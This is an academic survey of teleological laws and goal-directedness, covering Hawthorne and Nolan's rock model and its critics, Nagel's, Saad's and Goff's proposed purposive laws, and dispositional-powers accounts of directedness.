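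McDonough's test of responsiveness also supports the view that the rock has a goal. If the end moved a metre to the left, the rock would aim a metre to the left, whereas a fixed set of arrows would send it to the old place. The sceptic can reply that an ordinary force of attraction is responsive too. If the Earth pulls the rock, moving the Earth changes the rock's path, and we don't need to give the rock a goal to explain this. But a teleological law and a law of attraction can predict different motions. Aristotle held that if the Earth were where the Moon is, a piece of earth would move to the Earth's present place and not to the Earth. An attraction to the Earth could not explain this motion, because nothing in that place would be pulling the piece of earth, but a law with arrows still could.

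A sceptic might therefore accept that the arrows are no more basic than the end but insist that the end is no more basic either. McDonough mentions a similar objection to Leibniz, that if each form of a law follows from the other, perhaps neither is basic. The answer depends partly on what laws are. If they only summarise what happens, then two statements with the same consequences state one law, and neither statement is more basic. The most economical way to describe the arrows is still that they all point to the centre, which is some reason to include the end in the summary. If laws make things happen, there could be a further fact about whether the end determines the arrows, but no observation of falling rocks would reveal it.

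Hawthorne and Nolan chose an example simple enough to state exactly, but its simplicity also makes it easy to restate without mentioning an end, because the arrows in the shaft have something else simple in common. A richer example would be harder to restate. On Charles Taylor's proposal, the situations in which a rabbit runs west might have nothing in common except that survival requires it. Without the end, a basic law of that kind would become an endless list of cases.

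### Poured water

Ordinary laws can also be rewritten in teleological form. If a law of descent towards the centre is teleological, then any law under which something runs downhill seems to be teleological too. Bennett made this point against Leibniz with the example of a pool. Someone pours water in at one end, someone else takes out a bucketful at the other, and a beaver swims across the middle. Millions of molecules move in different ways, and the surface ends up flat. Bennett remarked that nobody had claimed to detect a teleological pattern in this.

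McDonough answers that people did detect such patterns for much of the history of science, and that we still talk of water finding its level and electricity seeking the easiest path. He also reasonably denies that a concept of teleology becomes empty if it applies to every physical event, since a feature shared by all events is still a feature of them. Mechanists hope to explain every event mechanically, and nobody thinks their success would make "mechanical" meaningless.

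The water in the pool levels out because of gravity and the forces between its molecules, and a physicist can derive the flat surface from these without treating it as a goal. In Hawthorne and Nolan's model, the rock's movement towards its end does not follow from anything else, so the pool need not have ends in the way the rock does. The law is therefore a candidate for basic teleology because of both its form and the fact that nothing more basic explains it. One could object to treating poured water as teleological and still accept that a world could have basic laws of this kind.

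### The Moon Stone

Kodaj's first counterexample is an imaginary rock called the Moon Stone. Every five seconds, unless restrained, it jumps instantaneously towards the Moon. Each jump covers 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance, or all of it if the Moon is no more than a kilometre away. Between jumps, the stone obeys the end-velocity rule and falls towards the centre of the Earth.

Suppose we release it from the Earth's surface when the nearest point of the Moon is 376,000 kilometres away. It falls for five seconds and then jumps to within 376 kilometres of the Moon. After another five seconds it jumps to within 376 metres, and after fifteen seconds in total it is on the Moon. During each of the three five-second periods, it falls 5 metres towards the Earth at our speed limit of 1 metre per second.

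Kodaj points out that the stone satisfies the end-velocity rule at every moment. The rule requires only that the stone do best for *some* period afterwards, however short, so the period can always end before the next jump. At 4.9 seconds, for example, the stone will be falling for the next twentieth of a second. At 5 seconds it has just arrived somewhere new, and it will be falling again for a while. By this test, the stone's goal is the centre of the Earth, even though it is on its way to the Moon.

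The natural repair is to require the stone to have a definite velocity throughout, which rules out jumps. Kodaj replies that the stone would then have no goal at all, which also seems wrong. A better repair is to compare how much nearer the stone gets to the Earth and to the Moon over longer intervals. In any five-second interval that includes a jump, it falls at most 5 metres towards the Earth and moves hundreds of kilometres, or at least hundreds of metres, towards the Moon. A defender could also say that the stone has two ends, since Kodaj stipulated that it obeys the Earth-seeking rule between jumps. If obeying this rule gives an ordinary rock an end, it is unclear why it would not also give the Moon Stone one, even if the jumps always outweigh the falls.

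A reviewer of Kodaj's paper objected that the Moon Stone is physically impossible and conflicts with our ordinary ideas about motion. Kodaj answered that this doesn't matter if the end-velocity rule is meant to state what goal-directedness must be in any possible world. He added that the rule could not be a weaker claim about what the laws of our world require, because it is false here. A stone released at the International Space Station orbits the Earth instead of heading for its centre.

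If Hawthorne and Nolan's rule is a definition of having a goal, Kodaj is right about this, and the rule also fails for reasons other than the Moon Stone. But the rule can also be treated as an example of a teleological law, which does not have to cover every other example. Describing a bat is enough to show that there could be a flying mammal, even though the description does not fit a flying squirrel. The rule governing the stone's jumps specifies what happens by reference to the Moon, so it is also a teleological law, but of a different form. If the Moon Stone is possible, as Kodaj says, it supports the claim that such laws are coherent.

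The equation for the rock supports this claim too. It has ordinary solutions, so there is no contradiction in a world where rocks move as the law requires. These solutions let a sceptic rewrite the law, but they also show that the law makes sense. This is a modest result, because many things that make sense are not true. Lowe, in *Metaphysical Essays*, a review of Hawthorne's whole book, praised its arguments but had "some doubts" whether metaphysics in this style helps us to understand the world we live in. The benefit here is mainly that a critic can no longer say that basic final causes are unintelligible unless rocks have minds or the future acts on the past, and has to argue instead that nothing in nature behaves as such a law would require.

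### Ends that are not places

Kodaj thinks a more fundamental problem is that few ends are places. A foetus develops into a baby, and a king may want to conquer Prussia, but neither is travelling towards a point in space, so it is not clear what end-velocity would mean for them.

A defender can answer by using a *space of states*, in which each point represents a possible condition of a system. A person's condition, for instance, could be a point on a graph with her temperature along one axis and the amount of water in her body along the other. Another point represents her healthy condition. As she recovers from a fever, she moves towards that point, and her end-velocity is the rate at which she does so. Physicists routinely use such spaces, often with very many dimensions.

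It is hard to say how far apart two states are. Suppose she is one degree too hot and half a litre short of water. Sweating out a tenth of a litre would remove roughly enough heat to cool her by one degree, but would leave her 0.6 litres short. We can combine the two differences by Pythagoras's theorem and measure her distance from health in litres. If one degree counts for as much as one litre, sweating reduces that distance from about 1.1 to 0.6. If one degree counts for only as much as a tenth of a litre, sweating increases it from about 0.51 to 0.6. Whether sweating is progress therefore depends on how degrees are weighted against litres, which the graph does not specify.

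Ordinary distance measures how close the rock is to its goal, but for anything else the law itself would have to specify the measure. That is coherent, and a physical law may contain constants that nothing else explains. But a law for the development of a foetus would need to specify how much each of thousands of chemicals counts relative to the others, and it would be hard to believe that these weightings were basic features of the world. The reply shows that Hawthorne and Nolan's model can be extended in principle, but the extended model would no longer be simple.

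A teleological law can use probability instead of a measure of distance. *Mind and Cosmos* (Yates 2013), a review of a book by Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who analysed goal-directed systems), quotes a proposal that some states are more probable than physics alone implies "simply because they are on the path toward a certain outcome". Such a law needs to identify which states lie on the path, but not how far each is from the end. Other ends may not involve physical states. In 2019, Saad suggested a basic law that biases experiences towards causing the effects they give reasons for.

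### When it pays to wait

Kodaj's other complaint is about speed, and a measure of distance would not answer it. In his example, Louis is trying to conquer Prussia and may win more decisively if he delays his attack. During the delay he makes no visible progress, and some other campaign would have brought him closer to his goal in that time, but he is still pursuing the conquest. Similarly, a foetus does not aim to become a healthy baby as fast as its chemistry allows.

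Waiting for a better moment and walking round an obstacle both involve accepting slow progress now, or even a retreat, for the sake of more progress later. The end-velocity rule forbids this, so the rock stays in the bucket and Louis would have to attack at once.

The rule could instead cover a longer period, so that the rock takes whichever path brings it nearest over the next four seconds. If the bucket is 30 centimetres deep, the straight path brings the rock 3.3 metres nearer before it sticks, while the slanting path brings it about 3.99 metres nearer, so the rock would go round the bucket. If the period is long enough, the rule becomes the quickest-route rule again. Hawthorne and Nolan gave up that rule only because rocks do not obey it, so it could still apply to generals and animals. There could be many teleological laws, each comparing paths over a different period, and different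 kinds of things could obey different laws.

Speed may be the wrong quantity to compare, even on the longest view. Louis may care more about winning decisively than about winning soon, in which case a law for him would have to compare the likely results of his campaigns, not their dates. For the foetus, the relevant quantity might be the probability of a healthy birth. We could replace end-velocity with either quantity and keep the law's general form, in which things take whichever available path does best by some standard that refers to the end.

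But pursuing a goal does not seem to require doing the best possible. Kodaj observes that a commander who wins a battle with heavier losses than the best possible commander would have suffered was still aiming to win. People usually reach their goals by adequate and rather wasteful routes. A defender could reply that the commander did the best he could under the constraints of his knowledge and fatigue. This threatens to make the claim trivial, because any behaviour is the best available if we count enough of its causes as constraints. It is better to concede that optimality was a feature of Hawthorne and Nolan's example, borrowed from the least-action principles of physics, and that a teleological law need only refer to the end in specifying what happens.

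### Aims without a target

Even this weaker requirement assumes that there is an end state for the law to refer to. Pruss argued in January 2025 that some aims have a direction but no target. An athlete who tries to run as fast as possible has no particular speed as her goal, because a higher speed would always suit her aim better. Pruss suggests that the growth of the eye may be similar. If the body aims at seeing as well as possible, sharper sight always fulfils that aim better. Such a purpose need not divide cases into normal and abnormal, because eyes fulfil it to different degrees rather than reaching or missing a required standard.

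In 2023, Pruss considered recovering targets by positing many of them. A Tetris player might aim to score at least one point, at least two points, and so on, and so have infinitely many ends. Even a record-breaking player would then fail at infinitely many of her ends and succeed at only finitely many, which seems odd. But Pruss came to think that this matches experience fairly well, since even someone who sets a record can feel some regret at not doing better. The higher scores might also matter less and less, so that the successes outweigh the failures.

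Hawthorne and Nolan's quickest-route rule makes no sense without a destination, but their end-velocity rule needs only a rate of progress. In a bottomless world where rocks seek to be as low as possible, the rocks have no final resting place, but we can still measure how fast each one is moving downwards, and a law could require them to take whichever path goes down fastest. Relying only on a rate of progress made the end easy to remove from the law, and it also allows the law to cover aims that have no end state. The rule would still be a poor one for a runner who wanted the best possible time for a mile, since she would sprint from the start and be exhausted before the finish.

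Pruss's hardest case is someone who wants to learn about a subject. She can't be aiming to know everything about it, or she would give up when she realised that was impossible. Nor can we list the facts she wants to know, because a beginner does not yet have the concepts needed to state many of them. We could score her by the number of truths she learns, but collecting as many as possible would be amassing trivia rather than learning. If we weighted truths by importance, she would be aiming at a score on a scale she cannot yet conceive of.

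Pruss replaces the single end with an ordering of possible outcomes, in which one outcome ranks above another if the agent pursues it more. The agent also counts some outcomes as successes, along with everything that ranks at least as high as any of them. A runner may count any mile under five minutes as a success but still prefer four minutes fifty to four minutes fifty-five. The ordering can be partial, so that some outcomes rank neither above nor below each other, as when a student could learn a good deal about the causes of a war or a good deal about its battles. An agent can also be wrong about whether an ordering exists. Pruss imagines someone trying to learn about "borogroves" without realising that the word is nonsense. He concludes that directed action follows the agent's *conception* of an ordering, which need not correspond to a real one.

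The end-velocity rule needs more than a partial ordering. A partial ordering can rank two results, but it does not measure how much better one is than the other, so it defines neither a rate of progress for the student nor a fastest path for a law to select. A law could still require that she never move to a lower-ranked state when a higher one is within reach, but this would leave much of her behaviour open. And if the ordering exists only in her conception of it, a law that referred to it would have to refer to her thoughts. Hawthorne and Nolan's rock needed no mind because its end was a place, but a law may not be able to refer to a learner's aim without referring to her mind.

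## Teleological laws proposed for mind, value and the cosmos, since 2012

Hawthorne and Nolan did not claim that their law governs rocks in our world, but since 2012 several philosophers have proposed teleological laws for the actual world. They want to explain things that they think ordinary physics leaves to luck: that life exists, that some living things are conscious and can reason, that our feelings suit our actions, and that the constants of physics allow any of this.

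### Four deaths in one family

The best-known proposal is Thomas Nagel's, in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). His argument depends on a demanding view of explanation. If four members of a family die in quick succession from unrelated causes, explaining each death explains why these four people died, but not why four members of one family died, which remains a coincidence. If a hereditary disease killed all four, their being related would be part of the explanation. Similarly, a calculator's circuits explain why a certain shape appears on the screen when someone presses 3, +, 5 and =. To explain why the calculator gives the *right answer*, we have to add that someone designed the circuits to do arithmetic.

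Nagel believes that physics cannot account for consciousness. If he is right, an evolutionary history in purely physical terms could at most explain why certain complicated organisms exist, not why they are conscious. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested to him that consciousness might be like the redness of blood, a side effect of useful features with no function of its own. Nagel replies that this would not explain why there are conscious beings *as such*. He wants an explanation that makes their appearance likely, and he wants the same for beings that can reason.

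Such an explanation could have two parts. First, physics must leave open several possible next states of the world, each with some probability. Second, a teleological law makes some of these states more probable than physics alone would, namely those on a path towards more complex systems and eventually living ones. Nagel cites Hawthorne and Nolan and borrows from their end-velocity rule by favouring steps on paths that lead faster towards the outcome. Under their rule a rock has to take the best path, but Nagel's law only makes matter more likely to do so.

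Nagel gives no formula, but one simple way to write such a law is

q(s) = p(s)w(s) / Σ p(s′)w(s′)

where p(s) is the probability that physics gives to the next state s, and w(s) is a weight that is larger for states on the path. The sum runs over all the possible next states and makes the new probabilities, q, add up to 1. Suppose that life required 40 chemical steps in a row, and that at each one physics made the right step and a wrong one equally probable. All 40 would then occur about once in a trillion attempts. If the right step had a weight of 9 and the wrong one a weight of 1, each right step would have a probability of 0.9, and all 40 would occur about once in 68 attempts.

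The weight of a state depends on both its present features and what it could develop into, so the law could favour a molecule even on a planet where life never appears.

### Why not chance or design?

Nagel rejects chance as an explanation for thinking beings because it would make their existence too accidental to count as explained. That makes chance a disappointing explanation, but it could still be true, since four deaths in one family are sometimes a coincidence. His case therefore depends on how improbable life and mind would be without a teleological law, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. He points out that scientists have not found a purely chemical explanation of how life began, but that is weak evidence that the explanation must be of a new kind.

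Nagel also rejects design. If God assembled the first living things, the laws of nature would explain only why life is possible, as physics explains why aeroplanes are possible but not why there are any. Nagel is an atheist and prefers an explanation from within nature. He adds that a theist could prefer one too, because a God who made the natural order would not need to keep intervening in it.

Nagel argues against an option that might seem simpler than either, an undirected physical law that happened to make life likely. He uses an argument from the philosopher Roger White, who thinks scientists look for such a law because of a confusion. Life seems to them too much like a product of design to be an accident, and since they rule out a designer as unscientific, they conclude that some physical law must have made life likely. But a law with no purpose behind it could have favoured any arrangement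 of molecules, so we have no more reason to expect life from an unknown law of this kind than from chance.

White's argument also counts against Nagel's law, unless teleological laws can favour only certain kinds of outcome. Nagel suggests that the favoured outcomes must have value, so that nature is "biased toward the marvelous", a phrase he adapts from White.

### What would the law predict?

Lott (2014) writes in *Explaining Value* that, on Nagel's account, value is the end that explains the emergence and evolution of living things. Nagel thinks that value entered the world with life, since things can go well or badly even for a bacterium, but not for a rock. Animals that feel pleasure and pain came later, followed by people who can recognise reasons for acting. Nagel hypothesises that life exists partly because value could not exist without it.

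Nagel has a further reason for bringing in value, which he develops in response to the philosopher Sharon Street. She argues that if natural selection shaped our moral judgements, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match moral truths that are independent of us, and she concludes that there are no such truths. Nagel agrees that the Darwinian account of our moral judgements conflicts with belief in such truths, but he concludes that the account is false. This will persuade only readers who are more confident of objective moral truths than of that account. Nagel grants that one can coherently deny such truths, and anyone who does has one fewer fact for a teleological law to explain.

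The main difficulty is saying what the law favours. To apply it, a chemist would need a weight for each possible state, and "value" does not supply these weights. We do not know whether a planet covered in bacteria has more of the relevant value than a planet with a few elephants. Because life also brings a great deal of suffering, Nagel denies that the law could be a tendency towards the good, and suggests a tendency towards many varied and complex forms.

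Complexity is easier to measure, but the change undermines Nagel's original argument. If the law favours complex forms, it explains why there are complex organisms, but their consciousness is again a further fact. By the standard he applied to the calculator, the law would not explain consciousness or value as such. Nagel could put consciousness back into the law, but almost any history of life would fit it until he said how much weight consciousness has against complexity, how conscious a creature must be, and whether a short life of agony counts as much as a long and happy one.

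Nagel recognises part of this problem. He says that teleological laws must be universal and not just describe a single goal-directed process, but we know of only one case in which life appeared. A law inferred from this case alone would add little to the statement that life did appear. He thinks we would need to find the same tendencies at much lower levels, for example in chemistry. He offers the hypothesis "without positive conviction", and is not certain that teleology without intention makes sense, though he sees no reason why it should not.

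### The luck of feeling pain

Bradford Saad's 2019 proposal has the narrower aim of explaining why experiences fit the behaviour that goes with them. Cutter and Crummett describe this fit in detail in *Psychophysical Harmony*, but they use it to argue for the existence of God. They begin by assuming dualism, here the view that experiences are not physical and that basic laws of nature connect them with brain states.

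When someone touches a hot pan, the heat puts her brain into a state that makes her pull her hand away. The basic laws pair this state with pain, which is bad and gives her a reason to pull away. They could conceivably have paired it with pleasure, so that she pulled away from something that felt good. If they had also paired the brain state for pleasure with pain, she would have sought out what hurt her. Pautz calls the actual arrangement *normative harmony*, because the reasons an experience gives us match the behaviour that goes with it. Similarly, in perception, the brain state that makes a person cup her hands to catch a ball comes with an experience of something round, which justifies her in believing that something round is there. It might have come with an experience of a triangle or of random static.

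What people say about their experiences also matches those experiences. People say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does. Many also say that no description of the brain seems to capture what an experience is like. The *meta-problem* of consciousness, as the philosopher David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why we find consciousness puzzling in this way. If the brain's physical workings explain everything we say, we would have said the same things even if they were false, so it seems lucky that they are true.

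Evolution cannot change basic laws, so natural selection can explain why we have a brain state that makes us avoid burns, but not why the basic laws pair this state with pain. Even if the brain causes both the feeling and the behaviour, that does not explain why they suit each other. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. In one, a crunch always comes before the word "HIGH" and a soft buzz before "LOUD", which a shared cause inside the machine can explain. In the other, a high note comes before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A shared cause would explain why each sound goes with its word, but not why the words *describe* the sounds.

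Some philosophers deny that it was luck that we avoid what causes us pain. They may argue that pain is bad only because it makes us avoid things, so anything else that played that role would also have been bad. Cutter and Crummett reply with the example of a mind that has no body but has exactly the experience of a torture victim. It avoids nothing, yet its experience is surely bad. A critic could say that the experience includes a desperate wish for the pain to stop, and that this wish makes it bad. But we can then ask why such wishes go with behaviour that tends to stop the pain. A physicalist can say that pain simply is the brain state that makes us avoid damage, so one could not have existed without the other. Cutter and Crummett answer that we cannot work out from physicalism in general which state pain is. Before investigating, we could not have ruled out that it was a state that made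 us seek damage.

That answer assumes that we can coherently imagine pain in a creature that welcomes it in every way, which some physicalists would deny. The
supposed improbability of harmony is also a judgement about how likely each conceivable set of laws was before we looked at the actual one, and people can reasonably disagree about this. This luck is not a statistical coincidence, as *Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning* points out, because nobody has surveyed many worlds and found that harmony is rare.

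### Saad's law

Dualists cannot remove the luck just by holding, as Saad does, that experiences affect the brain. Pleasure could still have caused people to pull away from things, and pain could have caused them to reach out. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that pain, if it has any effects, must dispose us to *try* to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett find this plausible for effects within the mind, but see no contradiction in a pain whose only physical effect is to put out a candle on the other side of the world.

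Saad therefore proposes a basic law about the effects of experiences. As Cutter and Crummett state it, an experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it, subject to certain constraints. Under this law, pain makes us pull away because it gives us a reason to. If experiences give us reason to think that consciousness is hard to explain in physical terms, they also tend to make us think and say so. The law is teleological because it picks out an effect by a standard the effect should meet.

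Saad's law could let natural selection explain why damage usually hurts, provided that heritable differences in the brain affect which feelings damage causes. If burns caused pleasure in some animals, the pleasure would, by this law, lead them to seek more burns, and they would soon die out. Animals that found burns painful would survive.

Saad's proposal also doesn't explain the apparent luck that there are any experiences at all. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the laws connecting mind and matter match the states of the universe in a way that produces experiences. Those laws might have linked experiences only to physical states that never occur, and a law about what experiences cause would then have had no effect.

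The law is harder to apply when reasons conflict. A dental patient's pain gives her a reason to push the drill away, but she also has a reason to keep still. To know what the law predicts, we have to know which response is most appropriate overall, and that requires something close to a complete theory of reasons. People also respond badly to their experiences, as when they panic at harmless spiders or put off seeing a doctor about a worrying pain. Saad can attribute these failures to the constraints, such as the way the brain is wired, but the more of our behaviour the constraints explain, the less is left for the law to explain.

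### Is the law as brute as the match?

Saad explains the puzzling match between experience and behaviour by proposing a law under which they match. If that law is *brute*, meaning that nothing explains it, a critic can say that Saad has moved the luck from the match to the law. There could have been a law under which experiences caused the *least* appropriate responses, or responses unrelated to reasons. The same criticism applies to Nagel's law and to any other teleological law that its defenders take as basic.

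If the criticism is that basic laws explain nothing, it also counts against every explanation in physics, since each ends in some law or fact that physicists cannot explain further. Newton's law of gravitation explained the tides and the orbits of the planets, although Newton could not say why it held. A basic law is worth accepting if it replaces many separate coincidences with one general principle. Saad's law arguably does this, since it covers pain, perception and our judgements about consciousness. The case for Nagel's law is weaker, because we have observed only one of the cases it was meant to explain, the appearance of life on Earth.

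Whether we should accept such a law also depends on how probable it was to begin with. Cutter and Crummett illustrate this with invented numbers. Someone thinks that God's existence is a tenth as probable as a universe without purpose, and that harmony is 50 times more likely if God exists. On learning of the harmony, she should multiply the two numbers and conclude that God's existence is five times as probable as the alternative. The same arithmetic applies to Saad's brute law. The law would then be well supported, but only because she began by thinking it a tenth as probable as its absence. If she had begun by thinking it a million times less probable, it would still be 20,000 times less probable afterwards.

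Saad's law is short, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the word "appropriate" stands for a whole theory of reasons, and no other known basic law refers to anything of the kind. Cutter and Crummett have no serious objection to the law itself, but they think such a law would be evidence for God, who would have a reason to want it. They also accept that harmony may support a view like Nagel's just as well, so by their own account the evidence does not favour either a designer or a basic teleological law over the other.

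### Constants that allow life

Philip Goff's essay *Purposeful universe*, connected with his 2023 book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe*, starts from physics instead of the mind. Several constants of nature seem to be *fine-tuned*: life would be impossible if their values were slightly different. One is the cosmological constant, which measures the force that makes the universe expand ever faster. If it were somewhat larger, matter would have flown apart too quickly for stars or planets to form. If it were less than zero, the universe would have collapsed in a fraction of a second. Goff puts the odds of getting all the constants right by luck at less than 1 in 10¹³⁶.

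Any exact set of values for the physical constants would be improbable, so improbability alone does not call for an explanation. Goff points out that we accept a stranger winning the lottery, since somebody had to win, but suspect cheating if the winner is the partner of the person who runs it, because he stood out before the draw. Goff thinks that constants that permit life stand out in the same way, because life has objective value. He concludes that the constants have the values they do *because* those values are right for life, and calls this directedness "cosmic purpose".

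Many physicists prefer to explain fine-tuning by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, so that some were bound to suit life. Goff thinks this is a fallacy. If the first person we see in a casino is winning again and again, we should not infer that the casino is full, because other gamblers would not make *her* luck any more likely. In his view, other universes likewise do not make *this* one more likely to permit life. Philosophers still dispute the comparison. If it fails, many universes could account for fine-tuning without any purpose.

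Goff also rejects an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who he thinks would have no right to allow the suffering we see, even for a greater good. Teleological laws are one way to keep the purpose without such a God. In an interview with the Templeton Foundation, he describes an impersonal tendency towards life that interacts with the familiar laws of physics in ways we do not yet understand. He credits the idea to Nagel.

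Nagel's law, however, does not obviously explain the constants. It makes some next states more probable than others, given the present state of the world. On the usual view, the constants have never changed, so the law could not have moved them from earlier values to the right ones. The law could help atoms to form living things, but it could not ensure that there would be atoms.

A teleological law could bias the constants towards life if a random process set their values. Goff discusses a theory in which new universes keep forming like bubbles, and in one version chance determines the constants of each. But he says there is no evidence that constants vary between bubbles, and he argues that fine-tuning is itself evidence against that version. In the version he favours, the constants are the same everywhere, so the law would have no random process to bias.

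A defender could instead propose a law that applies to the universe as a whole and requires its constants to permit life. This avoids the problem about time, but it is not the kind of law Nagel described. It is also much more open than Saad's to the objection that it is brute, because it covers a single case and adds little to the fact it is meant to explain.

Goff prefers *cosmopsychism*, the view that the universe is a conscious mind with its own goals. He notes that some people cannot make sense of purpose without a mind, although Hawthorne and Nolan's model is a reply to them. He also considers cosmopsychism simpler than a supernatural designer, which would exist in addition to the universe, because it attributes a mind to something we already believe in. Goff had already argued in *Did the universe design itself?* (2018) that a view of this kind explains fine-tuning more simply than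 either God or many universes.

This requires fewer new assumptions from someone who already thinks, as Goff does, that consciousness is everywhere in nature. According to Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose?*, he holds that even fundamental particles have a rudimentary consciousness and are disposed to respond rationally to what they experience. This resembles Saad's law, extended from brains to all matter. For anyone else, a mind the size of the universe is a large extra assumption, even if that mind does not count as a separate thing.

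A conscious universe has one advantage over a basic impersonal law, which would favour life for no further reason. If the universe can recognise that life is valuable, it has a reason to aim at life. Aquinas likewise explained natural ends by a mind that had them in view. But the problem about time remains. If the universe has had its constants for as long as it has existed, its mind could not have chosen them. A mind that existed before the constants and set them would begin to resemble the designer that Goff hoped to do without.

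## Goal-directedness as an irreducible power of things

Nagel's law and Goff's conscious universe would both direct individual things from outside. Aristotle thought that an acorn's end belongs to the acorn, and some philosophers now defend this idea by appealing to *powers*, or dispositions to produce certain effects. On the rival view, which Tugby calls categoricalism, properties such as mass and charge do not in themselves determine what things do, so separate laws of nature must. Believers in powers think that nothing could have an electron's charge without being disposed to repel other electrons. If a disposition is a way of being directed at an end, things have ends of their own.

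### A vase that never breaks

Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, describes a vase that is disposed to break when struck but melts in a furnace before anything strikes it. The vase never breaks, yet its fragility seems to point towards breaking, whereas being triangular does not seem to point towards anything. Similarly, salt is soluble in water even if a chemist uses it all up to make hydrochloric acid. Any theory of final causes has to allow for goals that are never reached, and powers can likewise point towards outcomes that never happen.

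The orthodox explanation uses a conditional: the vase points towards breaking only in the sense that it would break if something struck it. But suppose that a dead wire is attached to a device that would make it live as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, although it is not now disposed to do so. Conversely, a poison is disposed to kill, but it would not kill someone who took the antidote in time. We could add "provided that nothing interferes", but it is hard to define interference except as whatever stops the poison from doing what it is disposed to do. Kroll thinks that the search for a satisfactory conditional is hopeless and that we should take the directedness of powers as real.

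### Thoughts, powers and events in progress

George Molnar had already done so in his book *Powers* (2003). O'Connor (2004), in a review also titled *Powers*, describes Molnar's claim that the physical world contains "something very much like intentionality". Salt can be disposed to dissolve even if it never does, just as a boy can hope to meet a unicorn though none exist. Thoughts can also be indeterminate, as when someone thinks of a pint pot as being on the bar but in no particular spot. Molnar saw a parallel in radium, which is disposed to decay but at no fixed time.

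The second parallel is weak. Tugby, following Alexander Bird, points out that the thinker has left out a detail that she could fill in, whereas with a chancy process there may be no fact yet about what will happen. A more serious objection is that thoughts represent their objects, while electric charge does not represent anything. Molnar replied that some mental states are directed without representing, such as a pain in the foot, which is directed at the foot but does not *mean* the foot. O'Connor finds this reply provocative but too brief to convince. Even if it is right, a pain's being directed at a place is unlike a power's tendency to produce an effect, and a belief in unicorns does not tend to produce unicorns. Bauer (2022), in *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, still argues that powers share the essential marks of intentionality, but sharing some marks with thoughts does not make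 a power the same kind of thing as a thought.

In a passage that Kodaj quotes, Koons cites Molnar to support the conclusion that powers are "inherently teleological", and that whatever has the power to produce an effect has producing it as one of its natural functions. This attributes functions much more widely than Koons's earlier account, which excluded the ice in a cracked rock. Ice seems to have the power to hold cracks open, so it would now have that function, unless Koons denies that ice has powers of its own.

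Kroll agrees that powers are directed but thinks the directedness is teleological and has nothing to do with minds. On this view, for a vase to be fragile is for it to be in a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. When an object's disposition is activated, the object either immediately does what it is disposed to do or begins a process directed at that end. The process would reach its end if it continued without interruption. Salt placed in water begins a process directed at its having dissolved, and someone who takes it out halfway interrupts that process. It is still true that the salt would have dissolved if the process had continued, but the end explains why this is true.

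Kroll insists that this kind of directedness need not involve goals, purposes or functions, and compares powers with events in progress. If Steve's car breaks down while he is driving to Boston, the drive was still directed at his getting there. The universe's expansion is directed at its having expanded further, although that is nobody's goal. Conditionals cannot capture the directedness of events either. Mary, who is deluded and a poor swimmer, sets out from near Boston to swim the Atlantic and drowns after an hour. If nothing at all had interrupted her, she would have reached the other side. Even so, "she was swimming across the Atlantic" is false, because she was only trying to.

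Mary's case also shows that Kroll's notion of an end is very different from that of a final cause. She swam *in order to* reach the other side, so crossing was her end in the ordinary sense. Yet on Kroll's account her swim was not directed at her having crossed, because no crossing was in progress. Conversely, the expanding universe has an end in Kroll's sense but no purpose. Kroll could say that Mary's intention had an end of its own, but we would then need to know how the directedness of intentions differs from that of swims and universes.

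### What activates a power?

McKitrick (2017), in *Indirect Directness*, asks what it is to activate a disposition. If someone drops a vase in bubble wrap, it does not begin to break, and Kroll says the fall never activated its fragility. But the only evidence for this seems to be that the vase did not begin to break. If "activated" just means that the breaking has begun, then an activated disposition trivially leads either to breaking or to a process that would end in it.

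McKitrick also asks whether a vase directed at breaking when struck is aiming, in part, at being struck. That seems absurd, but if the vase is directed at breaking only once something strikes it, then it is not directed at anything while it sits on a shelf. Kroll could reply that the end is itself conditional. A night watchman aims all night to raise the alarm if there is a fire, though he does not want a fire. The question about activation is harder to answer, and it becomes more pressing when a thing has several powers at once.

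### The electron

For Molnar, Koons and Kroll, an electron is directed at repelling other electrons because it has the power to repel them. Kodaj objects that this is not what anyone means by having a goal. The electron does not strive to repel other electrons, it does not produce an electric field for the sake of repelling them, and there are no better or worse ways for it to repel them. We would learn nothing about goals by extending the word "teleology" to cover electrons.

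Kroll would agree that electrons have no goals, so the dispute is partly about a word. But the same difficulty arises for living things. A rabbit is disposed to look for food when hungry and to starve when there is none. If both dispositions are directed at ends, we still need to explain why the rabbit looks for food in order to eat but does not starve in order to die.

Tugby accepts that all powers, including an electron's, are directed at ends, but reserves the word "goal" for the ends of powers that are plastic and persistent. These powers belong to complex systems of the kind Ernest Nagel analysed. An electron has no alternative way of repelling its neighbour. Starving is not persistent either, since a rabbit that someone feeds does not look for another way to starve. Plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so Tugby draws no sharp line between goals and other ends.

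### What powers add

Reductive accounts already used plasticity and persistence. Powers mainly add a way to explain behaviour directed at goals that are not reached. Reductionists had trouble explaining what makes it true that Scheffler's trapped dog would have left if the door had opened. Tugby answers that the dog has a power to leave, a real property that it has now whether or not the door ever opens. In a related article, Tugby (2024) explores the idea that being goal-directed is itself a certain sort of power. Such a power can exist without being active, as in a heat-seeking missile still in its bay. It can also fail every time. A bird that regularly misses its prey because something interferes may still have the power to kill it.

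This allows for a fact about what an unreached goal was, but it does less to explain what made it that goal rather than another. A baby's crying can bring him milk or a cuddle, so he presumably has the power to get either. If nobody comes, which goal he had depends on which power was active, and we still lack an independent account of what activation is.

Tugby discusses a similar case, a doctor who can both heal and murder. He says that because she is benevolent, she has an immediate power only to heal, and would have to change radically to gain an immediate power to murder. It seems more natural to say that she could murder a patient this afternoon but does not want to. If we have to know what she wants before we can tell which powers she has, her powers cannot explain what makes something her goal.

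Another question is how salt can point towards a dissolving that never occurs. If pointing is a relation, the salt must be related to something. Tugby replies that the salt is directed at dissolving as a *type* of event, not at any particular dissolving. Aristotelians usually hold that a type exists only if it has at least one instance, so on their view solubility would have nothing to point to in a world where nothing ever dissolved. Tugby therefore prefers the Platonic view that types exist even without instances.

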